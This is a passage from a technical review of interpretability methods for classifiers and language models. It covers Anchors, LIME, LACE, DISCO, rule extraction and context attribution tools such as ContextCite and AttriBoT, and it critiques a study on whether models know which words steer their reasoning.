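| Ten-layer network, all positive reviews | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Ten-layer network, probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The match is better on reviews where the classifier was less sure. Lopardo and colleagues explain that when the classifier is confident, many sets of words qualify as anchors, and the software picks one more or less at random. The anchor's words for such a text will often have small prediction differences. Running Anchors several times shows whether the rule is one of many.

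### Missing and superfluous words

An anchor can also leave out a word that the class depends on. Lopardo and colleagues use a classifier that returns "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". If Anchors keeps only "good" fixed, a copy stays positive as long as at least one "very" remains. With four occurrences of "very", that happens in 93.75% of copies, which is below the threshold, so the rule lists both words. A fifth occurrence raises the share to 96.9%, and the rule then lists only "good".

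Removing every "very" changes the classifier's prediction for both reviews, but removing only one changes neither prediction. A check that removes occurrences one at a time would miss the word, just as the rule does. LIME doesn't have this problem because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

The fixed order for linear classifiers doesn't account for repeated words either. For example, a classifier might add 2 to a review's score for each "great" and 1 for each "good". In a review with one "great" and three uses of "good", Anchors would add "great" to the rule first, although removing "great" lowers the score by 2 and removing every "good" lowers it by 3.

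The opposite error is a rule that includes a word the classifier ignores. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the precision is exact, but it does happen in the software, which estimates precision from a sample. Removing such a word from the text has an effect of 0, whether or not other words are removed too. Dropping it from the rule's condition also leaves the precision unchanged.

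### LIME and Anchors on the same classifier

Lopardo and Garreau compared LIME and Anchors on logistic regressions, where the coefficients show how much each word contributes to the score. In one of their classifiers, "good" has a coefficient of 5, "love" has −1 and all other words have 0. On a positive review containing both words, LIME gives each word a weight, while Anchors returns only "good". An anchor lists words that secure the predicted class, so it leaves out words that count against that class.

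They also compared the words each method picked in real reviews with the words that contributed most to the classifier's score. If an anchor had three words, for example, they compared it and LIME's top three words with the three that contributed most. The average Jaccard similarity for Anchors was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDb. LIME recovered the important words better and was faster, taking 0.7 seconds on average to explain an IMDb review, compared with 34 seconds for Anchors.

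These figures show that the words of an anchor are a poor list of the most important words, but not that the anchor's rule is false. The comparison measures how well each method finds the words that contribute most, which LIME's coefficients are meant to identify. An anchor is meant to be sufficient for the prediction, and a sufficient set doesn't have to consist of the largest contributors. The contributions also count repeated words, which the order used by Anchors ignores. The low figures for Yelp and IMDb are consistent with Anchors choosing words almost at random when predictions are confident.

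### Anchors on detectors of machine-generated text

Most tests of Anchors on text use sentiment, where people already know which words should matter. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tests Anchors, LIME and SHAP on a task where people lack this knowledge, using them to explain the decisions of three detectors on documents written by people or by ChatGPT.

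One test removed the words that each method had selected and measured how the detector's accuracy changed. Another used hybrid documents, made by joining random sentences from human-written and machine-written texts. If the detector classified a hybrid as machine-written, LIME and SHAP scored a hit when their top word came from a machine-written sentence. An anchor has no top word, so its score was the share of its words that came from machine-written sentences.

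SHAP did best on faithfulness and stability, and neither Anchors nor LIME consistently beat the other. In a user study, people rated LIME's explanations as the most useful but became worse at predicting the detectors' decisions after seeing them, which shows that explanations can seem plausible without being faithful.

The removal test has the same limitation for Anchors as the table for the toy review. It tests whether the words in a rule are necessary, but the rule implies only that they are sufficient. Using the hybrid documents avoids removal but assumes that a detector bases its decision on sentences whose true origin matches that decision.

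The choice of replacement matters more for these detectors than for sentiment. Schoenegger and colleagues observed that replacing words with random ones makes a text look more human to the detectors, probably because it becomes less coherent. If the unknown-word token has a similar effect, almost any set of words will have a high precision for "human", and few will for "machine". In their example of a rule, the detector predicts "machine" in 70% of cases when a document contains "delve". The word would explain a lot if the detector predicted "machine" for only 20% of the copies in which no words were kept, but nothing if it did so for 70%.

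### LACE: rules from neighbours, differences from the model

Anchors measures only whether a set of words is sufficient. LACE, which Eliana Pastor and Elena Baralis introduced in 2019, combines rules with prediction differences. Pastor (2021), in *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI*, describes the procedure in full:

1. Find the K training cases most similar to the case that needs explaining, and record the class the model gives each of them.
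2. Learn if-then rules from these neighbours, and keep those whose conditions the case meets.
3. On the original model, measure the prediction difference for each attribute, for the set of attributes in each rule, and for the union of all those sets.
4. Compare the difference for the union with the difference for removing every attribute. If the gap is less than 0.02, stop. Otherwise, increase K and repeat.

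LACE represents a missing attribute by averaging the model's output over values taken from the data. With h rules, step 3 needs at most h + 1 joint differences instead of one for every subset of attributes.

Step 3 can expose a rule that only reflects a correlation, because it measures prediction differences on the model itself, while the rules come from an imitation of the model. For instance, if LACE found the "refund" rule only because of a correlation in neighbouring messages, removing "refund" would have no effect, while removing the whole message would change the class. Step 4 would then reject the rule and look for others.

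The search also ends if the gap starts to grow or K becomes too large, so the final gap can be larger than 0.02. A user should therefore read the gap along with the rules. A small gap means less if the rules cover nearly all the attributes, since removing their union then removes almost everything.

### The Monk-1 example

Monk-1 is an artificial dataset with six attributes, a to f. The class is 1 if a = b or if e = 1, and 0 otherwise. Pastor explains the prediction for a case with a = 3, b = 3 and e = 1, which meets both conditions. A neural network gave class 1 a probability of 1.00, and LACE found two rules:

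- if e = 1, then class 1
- if a = 3 and b = 3, then class 1

We can work out what the differences should be if the network has learned the formula perfectly. In this dataset, a and b each have three possible values, and e has four. If all values are equally likely, the probabilities are as follows.

| Attributes removed | Probability of class 1 | Prediction difference |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | |
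| a, b or e alone | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 |
| a and e | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b and e | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all six | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing a and b leaves e = 1, and removing e leaves a = b. Either is enough for class 1, so the output changes only when attributes from both rules are removed. The 0.5 in the lower rows is 1 − (2/3 × 3/4), because a random a differs from b with probability 2/3 and a random e differs from 1 with probability 3/4.

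Pastor's measurements follow this pattern. The difference was small for e, close to 0 for the other attributes and for a and b together, and large for the union. An earlier paper, *Deriving Local Internal Logic for Black Box Models* (Pastor, 2018), explains a different case with a = b = 1 and e = 1. There, removing a, b or e alone gave a positive difference, but again only removing all three together changed the prediction sharply. A trained network learns the formula approximately, so the differences are unlikely to be exactly 0.

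In the table, removing only a and e has the full effect, so the union isn't the smallest set that matters. LACE never measures that pair because it is neither one rule's set nor the union. A large difference for the union shows that the rules together cover what the prediction depends on, but not that every attribute in them is needed.

A naive Bayes classifier also predicted class 1 for the 2021 case, with a probability of 0.99, but LACE found only the rule for e = 1 for it. Naive Bayes cannot represent whether two attributes are equal, so the other rule's absence correctly describes the classifier. Two models can thus predict the same class for different reasons, and rules learned from the true labels would have hidden this difference.

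All of this evidence comes from tabular data, and the largest of Pastor's datasets has 11 attributes. Useful neighbours would be harder to find for a text classifier, because its vocabulary may have tens of thousands of words and two reviews with similar opinions may share very few of them.

Step 4 also needs care with text. In the toy review, the rules "if 'excellent', then positive" and "if 'superb', then positive" cover all the praise. Deleting both words lowers the probability of the positive class by 0.684, and deleting the whole text lowers it by 0.612. The gap of 0.072 exceeds LACE's limit, but it arises because deleting the whole text also removes "slow", which lowers that probability.

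### Rules for a whole classifier

Anchors and LACE explain one prediction at a time. A global set of rules is supposed to describe a classifier on all texts, and researchers usually judge it by fidelity.

In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) extracted rules from a neural network that sorted newsgroup posts into four subjects. Their method first multiplies each word's input value by its gradient and keeps only the sign. A word that is present gets 1 if it raises the probability of the predicted class and −1 if it lowers it, while an absent word gets 0. A standard rule learner then fits if-then rules to the network's predictions, using the 1,000 most informative words.

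The rules reached an average F-score of 0.80. The F-score combines precision with recall, which here is the share of the posts in a class, as predicted by the network, that the rules also put in that class:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Class | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Electronics | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
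| Cryptography | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The rules are seldom wrong when they apply, but they miss between a fifth and two fifths of each class, which a single F-score of 0.80 doesn't show. The figure is also optimistic, because the researchers tried many settings, kept the rules with the highest score, and measured that score on the same posts they had fitted the rules to.

Different sets of rules can also have similarly high fidelity. Sushil and colleagues compared their chosen rules with others whose F-scores were within 1% of the best. For cryptography, the alternatives shared on average only 50% of their rules with the chosen set but classified 97% of the posts identically. Prediction differences for the words on which such sets disagree can help choose between them.

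### Decision lists with phrases

Rules based on single words miss negation and word order. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) later used skipgrams in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*. These are sequences of up to four words that may skip up to two words in between, so "no infection" can be a condition in a rule and also match "no sign of infection". They fitted the rules to the training texts and measured fidelity on other texts, which makes the results more trustworthy than those of 2018.

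The classifiers were LSTMs, and the task on real hospital notes was to recognise patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With discharge notes included, 16 rules had a fidelity of 97.9%. Several of them checked for the word "sepsis", so the classifier largely relied on a diagnosis already in the notes. Without discharge notes, fidelity fell to 77.3% and the number of rules rose to 196.

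Rules fitted only to the presence of skipgrams, without gradients, did much worse, with a fidelity of 61.7% on the discharge notes. Sushil and colleagues take this as evidence that gradients make rules more faithful. Part of the gap may have another explanation, because both of their papers use the gradients of the class that the network predicted. The same word may therefore count as strong positive evidence when the network predicts sepsis and as negative evidence when it doesn't. The sign then partly reveals the output that the rules are supposed to predict. Applying such a rule to a new text also requires running the network first.

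On film-review sentences, they compared their method with a global version of Anchors, which selects a few anchors from individual reviews to represent the classifier. Fidelity was 80.2% for their 87 rules and 70.3% for ten rules from Anchors, so the comparison partly reflects the number of rules. The ten rules are also odd. They include "if 'the', then negative", "if 'a', then positive" and "if 'no', then positive". The first two contradict each other in the many reviews that contain both "the" and "a".

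A local anchor with high precision on altered copies of one review may not have high precision on other reviews, which lack the rest of the original text. If the original prediction was confident, even "the" could have qualified as an anchor. Deleting "the" from a sample of reviews and averaging the change in the prediction would quickly show whether the classifier responds to it.

### DISCO and the agreement score

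Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, built a test of this kind into the search for rules. DISCO looks for shortcuts, which are phrases that lead a classifier to a class regardless of what the rest of the text means. It works in three steps:

1. Find word sequences that occur often in the training texts.
2. Keep those that are strongly associated with one of the model's predicted classes.
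3. Place each remaining sequence in neutral contexts and keep it only if the model still predicts the same class.

Step 2 uses normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is 0 if the sequence s and the class y are independent and 1 if they always occur together:

NPMI = log(P(y given s) / P(y)) / −log P(s and y)

The "refund" rule has an NPMI of 0.96, so checking association alone would not reveal a problem with it. Step 3 is also needed because it changes the text and reruns the model. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier kept predicting "negative" when "because he's" appeared in new contexts, although the phrase expresses no opinion.

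A context is neutral if the model gives both classes a probability near 0.5 without the phrase. Using neutral contexts keeps other strong evidence out of the test, but it also lets a weak phrase pass. If the neutral contexts have probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, a phrase that adds slightly more than 0.2 to the log-odds will move them all above 0.5. In a review with clear opinions, such a phrase would rarely change the class. The test establishes the direction of an effect better than its size, so a report should also give the average change in probability or log-odds.

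To measure faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues compare each rule with attribution scores for individual texts. Their agreement score is high if the words in the rule have the highest attribution scores. To calculate it, they take the rule's words among the top k, divide each word's score by log₂(rank + 1), add up the results, and divide the total by the highest total those words could have reached.

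In their example, a text consists of the words a, b and c, with attribution scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The rule contains a and b. With k = 2, the top words are b and c, so only b counts:

agreement = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 / log₂ 3) = 0.89

The score is high even though the word "a" ranks last. If "a" had an attribution score of 0, the agreement would be a perfect 1, because a word with no score adds nothing to either total. The measure therefore doesn't penalise a rule for including a useless word. It also compares one explanation with another, and both may be wrong about the model. The lowest result that Zhang and colleagues mention is 0.695, on film reviews.

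Better evidence comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data and checked whether DISCO recovered them. DISCO found all of them on MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages. This shows that it can detect shortcuts a model has learned, at least when they are frequent enough to pass the first step.

These studies date from before 2025 and used logistic regression, LSTMs, BERT and similar networks, so their fidelity figures are of historical interest. The measures would have the same weaknesses when applied to a larger model.

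### Testing global rules with marginal effects

Average marginal effects can test a global rule one condition at a time. If the rule requires a word, removing that word from texts that meet the rule should lower the probability of the rule's class on average. Counting how often the predicted class changes is also useful, because a rule predicts classes.

The rule "if 'excellent', then positive" holds for both toy documents that contain the word. Removing the word from them tests whether it is necessary. The average effect is 0.342, and only one document changes class. Inserting the word into the other two documents tests whether it is sufficient. The average effect is 0.723, and both documents become positive, as the rule predicts.

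If a rule requires a word to be absent, the test has to insert it. The rule "if 'excellent' is absent, then negative" also holds for all four toy documents, and the two insertions just described show that the classifier responds to the absence. But the rule would fail on a review that contains "superb" and not "excellent", and none of the four documents does. A good result on a sample applies only to the combinations of words that occur in it.

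Real rules can have many such conditions. One of the 2018 rules assigns a post to electronics if it contains "used" and lacks eight other words, among them "people", "key", "medication" and "did". The rule was right for 36 of the 43 posts it covered. Sushil and colleagues conclude that the network works by elimination, so the absence of "medication" rules out medicine and the absence of "key" rules out cryptography.

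That is a claim about the network, and the rule alone can't establish it. The rule learner may have added "medication" only because it helped to separate the posts. Inserting the word into the 43 posts would show whether the network responds to it. If this lowered the probability of electronics by 0.30 on average, but inserting an unrelated word of similar frequency lowered it by only 0.02, the network would respond to "medication" as the rule suggests. If both words lowered the probability by 0.02, the condition would be a by-product of fitting the rule. This network ignores word order, so the tester could insert the word anywhere.

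If inserting a word makes a text fail one rule's condition, a later rule in the list may still assign the text to the same class. The check should therefore compare the model's prediction on the altered text with the prediction of the whole list.

### A protocol for checking rules

The tests above fit into a single procedure for one text and the rules that apply to it. The tester first fixes the class, the removal operator and the scale, and then takes these steps:

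1. Keep the words of one rule, replace the others at random, and compare the precision with that for keeping nothing.
2. Remove each word of the rule separately, including all its occurrences.
3. Remove all the words of the rule together.
4. Remove the union of all the rules, and compare the effect with that of random sets of the same size.
5. Measure the prediction difference for every word outside the rules, and list those with a larger difference than any word inside.

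For a global rule, the tester repeats the steps on a sample of texts that meet its condition, and inserts any words that the rule requires to be absent. The table shows how to read the results.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision is no higher than for keeping nothing | The condition does not secure the class, however high its precision |
| Every word of the rule has a large difference | The prediction depends on each of them |
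| Single words have little effect, but the whole condition has a large one | Words within the rule can replace one another |
| The whole condition has little effect, but the union has a large one | The rules are alternatives, as in Monk-1 |
| The union has little effect, but precision is well above the baseline | The rules are correct, but other evidence in the text is also sufficient |
| The union has little effect, and precision is at the baseline | The rules probably name words that only accompany the ones the model uses |
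| A word outside the rules has a larger positive difference | The rules omit something that the output depends on |
| A word outside the rules has a larger negative difference | The text contains evidence against the class, which such rules do not list |

In the toy review, the rules for "excellent" and "superb" are alternatives. Each has a precision above the baseline, but the probability falls only when both words are removed. Step 5 adds "slow", a complaint that neither rule includes.

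Precision and probability results can seem to conflict because precision measures only changes of class. If a rule has a precision of 1 and a word outside the rule has a large positive prediction difference, the word affects the predicted probability but not the predicted class.

The protocol gives a different result for the review "Slow service", which the toy classifier labels negative. The rule "if 'slow', then negative" has a precision of 1, but so does keeping none of the words, because the classifier gives an empty text a probability of only 0.119 for "positive". Removing "slow" doesn't change the class because negative is the classifier's default, so no rule about the words in this review can explain the label. The correct rule is "if neither 'excellent' nor 'superb' is present, then negative". Inserting "excellent" confirms this by raising the probability of "positive" from 0.047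 to 0.731.

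## Prompts to large language models and the models' own accounts

Computing a prediction difference for a classifier takes a single subtraction, because the classifier returns a probability for each class. A large language model answers a prompt with text, which can't be subtracted, so the user first has to choose a number that describes the output.

Prompts often include context, which is material for the model to answer from, such as passages from a search engine. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "context attribution" for finding the parts of the context that led the model to a statement.

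### The probability of a fixed response

The usual solution is to keep the original response and measure how probable it is with and without part of the prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage as:

score = log p(response, given the full prompt) − log p(response, given the prompt without the passage)

The user feeds the model the original response instead of having it generate a new one, and records the probability of each token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the response given the prompt.

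Suppose a prompt contains a museum's opening hours and asks when the museum closes, and the model replies "At six".

| Prompt | p("At") | p("six") after "At" | p(response) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.33 |
| Without the opening hours | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −2.66 |

The opening hours have a score of 2.33, so they make the response about ten times as likely. Nearly all of that score, 2.20, comes from the token "six".

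Some researchers divide by the number of tokens, because long responses always have very low probabilities. In the example, the mean is 1.17 per token. Averaging makes responses of different lengths comparable, but it dilutes an effect on a single word. If "six" were the only affected token in a response of 100, the mean would change by 0.022.

Scores computed for a fixed response also apply only to its exact wording. If removing a word from the prompt makes the model prefer "At 6 pm" to "At six", the word gets a high score even though both responses give the same answer.

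Many commercial models return text without probabilities. For such models, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) measure how similar the model's response to an altered prompt is to its original response, in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. In their example, a model answers that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston". Removing "and raised" from the context changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", and the similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.4, although the birthplace is still right. They report that some of the similarity measures they use give explanations close to those from log-probabilities.

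### The divergence between next-token distributions

Another option is to compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the distributions with and without the removed word, and the sums run over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is at most 0.693, which it reaches when the distributions have no token in common.

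The next table shows two invented removals for a model with a vocabulary of three tokens.

| | Removal A | Removal B |
|---|---|---|
| p("six") | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.60 |
| p("five") | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.30 |
| p("noon") | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Divergence | 0.006 | 0.069 |
| Fall in log p("six") | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Most likely token | changes to "five" | stays "six" |

Removal B has more than ten times the divergence of removal A, but only removal A changes the most likely token. A system that always picks the most likely token would therefore write a different word only after removal A.

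The divergence has no sign and counts changes among tokens that the model didn't generate, so it is suited to testing whether a word had some influence on the next token. The change in log-probability is better for testing whether a word supported the response, because its sign shows the direction of the effect.

### Generated words become input

Every token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. In the response "The museum closes at six, so you have an hour left", the word "six" is part of the input when the model generates "hour". Anyone removing words therefore has to decide whether to alter only the prompt or the response as well.

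Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a single statement by its probability given the prompt and the response so far. If a user removes the opening hours from the prompt and scores "you have an hour left", the opening hours may score close to 0, because the first half of the response still gives the closing time and the model can work out the answer from that. This is another case of redundancy, in which the model wrote the second copy.

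The opening hours still count toward the score for the whole response. A passage's scores for consecutive statements add up to its score for the complete response, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. To find the passage's full effect on the later statement, the user can remove the passage and let the model write a new response. This takes longer than scoring an existing response, and the new one may differ in many other ways.

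The problem gets worse when a model writes pages of reasoning before its answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that existing attribution methods then tend to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate text instead of the prompt. The paper's method, FlashTrace, traces importance back through the reasoning to the prompt. Attributing the answer to the intermediate text can be correct, since the answer may depend directly on it, but this doesn't show a user which part of the original document mattered.

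### Removing passages before words

Removing the words of a 2,000-word prompt one at a time takes 2,001 runs, each on a long text. Liu and colleagues' system, AttriBoT, reduces this computation in three ways.

In an autoregressive model, the internal values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Deleting the 500th word therefore leaves the values for the first 499 words unchanged, so the program can store and reuse them. In theory this halves the work, but in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster. The scores were the same apart from rounding errors.

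AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first. It joins the highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter context, then removes their sentences one at a time. The same method works for words. Suppose the 2,000 words form 20 paragraphs of equal length, and the user keeps the two with the highest scores. The first stage takes 21 runs on the full prompt, and the second takes 201 runs on a text a tenth as long. If computation is proportional to length, the two stages together equal about 41 full runs instead of 2,001.

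Liu and colleagues tested the assumption behind this step on Llama 3.1 70B, using questions from HotpotQA that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. This is good evidence for sentences, but it may not hold for words, which depend on one another much more. This step can also fail when two paragraphs state the same fact, because the first stage may discard both.

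The third way to reduce computation is to get the scores from a smaller model in the same family, which only has to assign probabilities to the response that the large model wrote. On HotpotQA, the large model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 with those from a model with 1 billion. A small model can also pick a shortlist for the large model to rescore. The ten sentences that the 8-billion model ranked highest included 85% of those that the large model scored unusually high.

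Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. The main test of the combinations measures whether they rank the few most influential passages near the top. This test is enough for finding candidates, but an explanation that predicts how much the output will change is best checked by repeating the important removals on the original model.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also start with paragraphs and work down to sentences, phrases and words, refining only the parts that matter most. Their version of LIME limits how many units it removes at once, which keeps the altered prompts close to the original.

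### Sparse surrogates

ContextCite reduces the number of runs by fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does. In each run, it deletes a random selection of sentences, with every selection equally likely, and measures the log-odds of the original response. It then fits the surrogate to these measurements with LASSO, which sets most coefficients to exactly 0.

ContextCite works if only a few sentences in the context matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant if removing it at least doubles or halves the probability of the response, and they found that the number of relevant sentences was often small even in long contexts. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 altered contexts, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98, one for each sentence.

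A ContextCite coefficient reflects a sentence's effect when about half of the other sentences are missing, so it is not an estimate of the leave-one-out score. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had most of the influence, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, so the two kinds of score should be similar. They would differ for redundant sentences, as they did for the two words of praise in the toy review.

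An indirect way to compare the methods is to remove each one's top-ranked passage and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls. Exact leave-one-out scores would always pick the passage whose removal causes the largest fall. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran this test on questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Fall for ContextCite's top passage | Fall for AttriBoT's top passage |
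|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 64.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 61.7 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 40.9 | 41.1 |

If both methods divided the articles into the same passages, AttriBoT must often have missed the passage that most influenced Llama, and ContextCite must often have missed the one that most influenced the smaller Qwen model. High correlations on one model and dataset therefore don't guarantee high correlations on another.

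Liu and colleagues compared the methods more directly by checking how well each finds the passages with the highest exact scores. AttriBoT matched ContextCite with far less compute. This test favours AttriBoT because AttriBoT is designed to approximate those exact scores.

### Sketching all the scores at once

AttriBoT and ContextCite come without a guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer one, under an assumption about the model. They give each token a dial that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed) and gradually reduces how much attention other positions pay to the token. The output then changes smoothly with the dials, so its derivatives at the full prompt can approximate the effect of removing a token:

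output without the token ≈ output on the full prompt + first-order term + second-order term + …

One gradient calculation gives the first-order terms for all tokens. The higher-order terms correct for nonlinearity, but calculating them exactly for every token can take a lot of computation. Sketching estimates them for each token by changing all the tokens' inputs at once by random amounts and measuring how the gradient changes. Each estimate is noisy because the other tokens' inputs changed too, but averaging over many sets of random changes reduces the noise. The tokens with the noisiest estimates get an exact calculation instead.

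For an error proportional to a chosen ε, the method needs a number of evaluations proportional to:

√log(1/ε) / ε

The number of evaluations does not depend on the length of the prompt. For ε = 0.01, it is about 215 times an unspecified constant. With that many evaluations, all the estimates are within the permitted error with a probability of 99%. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to the same kind of evaluation can reduce the number by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary run because it includes higher derivatives, and it requires access to the model's internals.

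The guarantee assumes stability, which means that the derivative terms shrink quickly as their degree r rises:

size of the degree-r terms ≤ α(B) / B^r, for every B > 0

Here α(B) is a bound that must not grow with the length of the prompt. The permitted error is ε × α(4), so the guarantee is useful only if α(4) is fairly small. With ε = 0.01 and α(4) = 50, a score could be wrong by up to 0.5.

Nobody has shown that large models are stable on long prompts. Liaw and colleagues tested a single prompt with 12 passages on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and found that the terms shrank over the first four degrees. Before this, they had exactly measured the passage that contained the answer and left it out of the sketch. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing the 12 passages one by one may be faster. The method also approximates attention masking, so its scores can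 differ from deletion scores even if every estimate is accurate.

### Passages the model has already learned

Even an exact score can mislead when the model can predict the answer without the passage. Suppose the museum's hours appeared in the training data, so the model gives "six" a probability of 0.95 with the passage and 0.90 without it. The passage then adds only 0.05 to the token's log-probability, compared with 2.20 in the earlier example, although it states the answer just as clearly.

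Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what a model had learned. They fine-tuned the three models in the table above on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They prepared 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the training collection and three from texts they had kept out of it. They compared the scores before and after fine-tuning.

ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM use the log-probability of the response, and their scores fell after fine-tuning. The scores of TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

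The rankings of the passages also changed after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues measured the agreement between the rankings before and after on a scale where 1 means identical and the top ranks count most, and found values between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33, so some of the rankings agreed hardly more than random orders would. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might also have reordered the passages, so it is less clear how much of the change comes from learning them. A control model trained on such text would settle this.

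Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure, because the passage supports the answer as much as before. But a low score correctly describes the effect of deletion, since the model would have given the same response without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. A leave-one-out score measures only causes, so a low score is not a reason to discard a passage as irrelevant evidence.

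The scores also don't show where the model got its information. Trinh and colleagues used them to guess whether each passage came from the training collection. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A fact is harder to delete from a model's training than from a prompt, but a user can change the passage instead, for example by writing that the museum closes at seven. If the model now answers "At seven", it uses the passage. If it still answers "At six", it either ignores the passage or gives more weight to what it learned in training.

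### Asking a model about its own words

A model's own account of its output is another kind of explanation. The same measurements can test it, provided that it predicts the effect of a specific change. Jiang and colleagues asked four models for such predictions: two Qwen 3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and two Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion. The models reasoned in writing about school maths problems, exam questions, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The test for single words has four steps:

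1. Choose a word in the model's reasoning and record the next-token distribution at that point.
2. Delete one earlier word of the reasoning and record the distribution again.
3. Keep the deleted word as a "pivot word" if its deletion changes the most likely token, and if the word that the model actually wrote is the most likely one before or after the deletion.
4. Mark the pivot word in the text and ask the same model whether deleting it would change the next word.

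Deleting any of the pivot words changed the most likely token, so "no" is the wrong answer for all of them. On 100 questions from each dataset, the Qwen models answered "no" for 31.3% to 79.7% of their pivot words and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%, depending on the model and dataset. Larger models were mostly no better than smaller ones from the same family.

Another test compares the model's own account with the effect of deleting prompt words on the whole response. Jiang and colleagues deleted each prompt word and selected those whose deletion changed the response's mean log-probability per token by at least 0.1, in either direction. They then asked the model whether the response depended on the word. The share of "no" answers ranged from 9.1% to 68.0%. Some shares rest on very few words, such as one of 25% that is two words out of eight. When the threshold was raised to 0.5, the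 highest share fell from 68.0% of 269 words to 29.4% of 17.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models largely do not know which words steer their reasoning, but these numbers do not support so strong a claim.

### Near-ties, positions and missing controls

A word can count as a pivot because two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In the paper's main example, the reasoning contains "completely safe and harmless", and 17 words after "and" the model has to continue "While they are not a". "Complete" has a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%. Without "and", "complete" falls to 8.5%, a drop of about 0.53 in log-probability, and "significant" becomes the most likely token. But "complete" led by only 2.3 percentage points, and the same drop would not have changed the most likely token if the lead had been 50 points. Had the model sampled from its probabilities, it would have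 written "complete" only about one time in seven, even with "and" present.

A correct answer requires information about the close rival as well as about the influence of "and". The model's "no" is wrong about the most likely token, but it isn't quite a denial that "and" has any influence. Reporting the share of "no" answers separately for narrow and wide leads would show how much near-ties matter.

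Near-ties can't explain the results for whole responses. For a response of 100 tokens, a change of 0.1 in each token's natural log-probability adds up to 10, which multiplies or divides the probability of the response by about 22,000.

Some of the change may also come from side effects of deletion, which leaves the ungrammatical "completely safe harmless" and shifts the position of every later word. For prompt words, Jiang and colleagues also tried an operator that keeps all positions and blanks the word's stored internal values. On at least 90% of the maths problems, for both models tested, this operator and deletion agreed on the most influential word that the model had judged irrelevant. This suggests that the side effects matter little for prompt words, but it doesn't test the flips within the reasoning.

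A bigger gap is that the reported error rates cover only pivot words, whose deletion had an effect. A model that always answered "no" would have an error rate of 100%, and one that always answered "yes" would have a rate of 0%, although neither model's answers would depend on the word. If a model answers "no" for 60% of its pivot words and also for 60% of the words without an effect, its answers carry no information. If it answers "no" for 98% of the words without an effect, its answers partly distinguish the two groups. The Gemma models' lower error rates may mean that they report the effects of words more accurately, or only that they are more inclined to answer "yes".

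The question about whole responses was also leading. Jiang and colleagues told the model that numbers almost always matter and that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. They asked whether the response used the word's specific meaning, which is different from asking whether deleting the word would change the response's probability. They acknowledge that the wording favours "no" for common words and that they didn't test a neutral version. The question about single words did not have this flaw.

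### Human ratings and outside judges

Jiang and colleagues also rated 150 pivot words for which the smaller Qwen model had answered "no". Three of the researchers rated 50 words each and judged 87% of the words superfluous to the reasoning. This supports the claim that many of the words contribute little to the argument. It doesn't show that the "no" answers were right, because the raters judged relevance, while the deletions had measured influence. Each word had only one rater, so the ratings don't show how much different people would agree.

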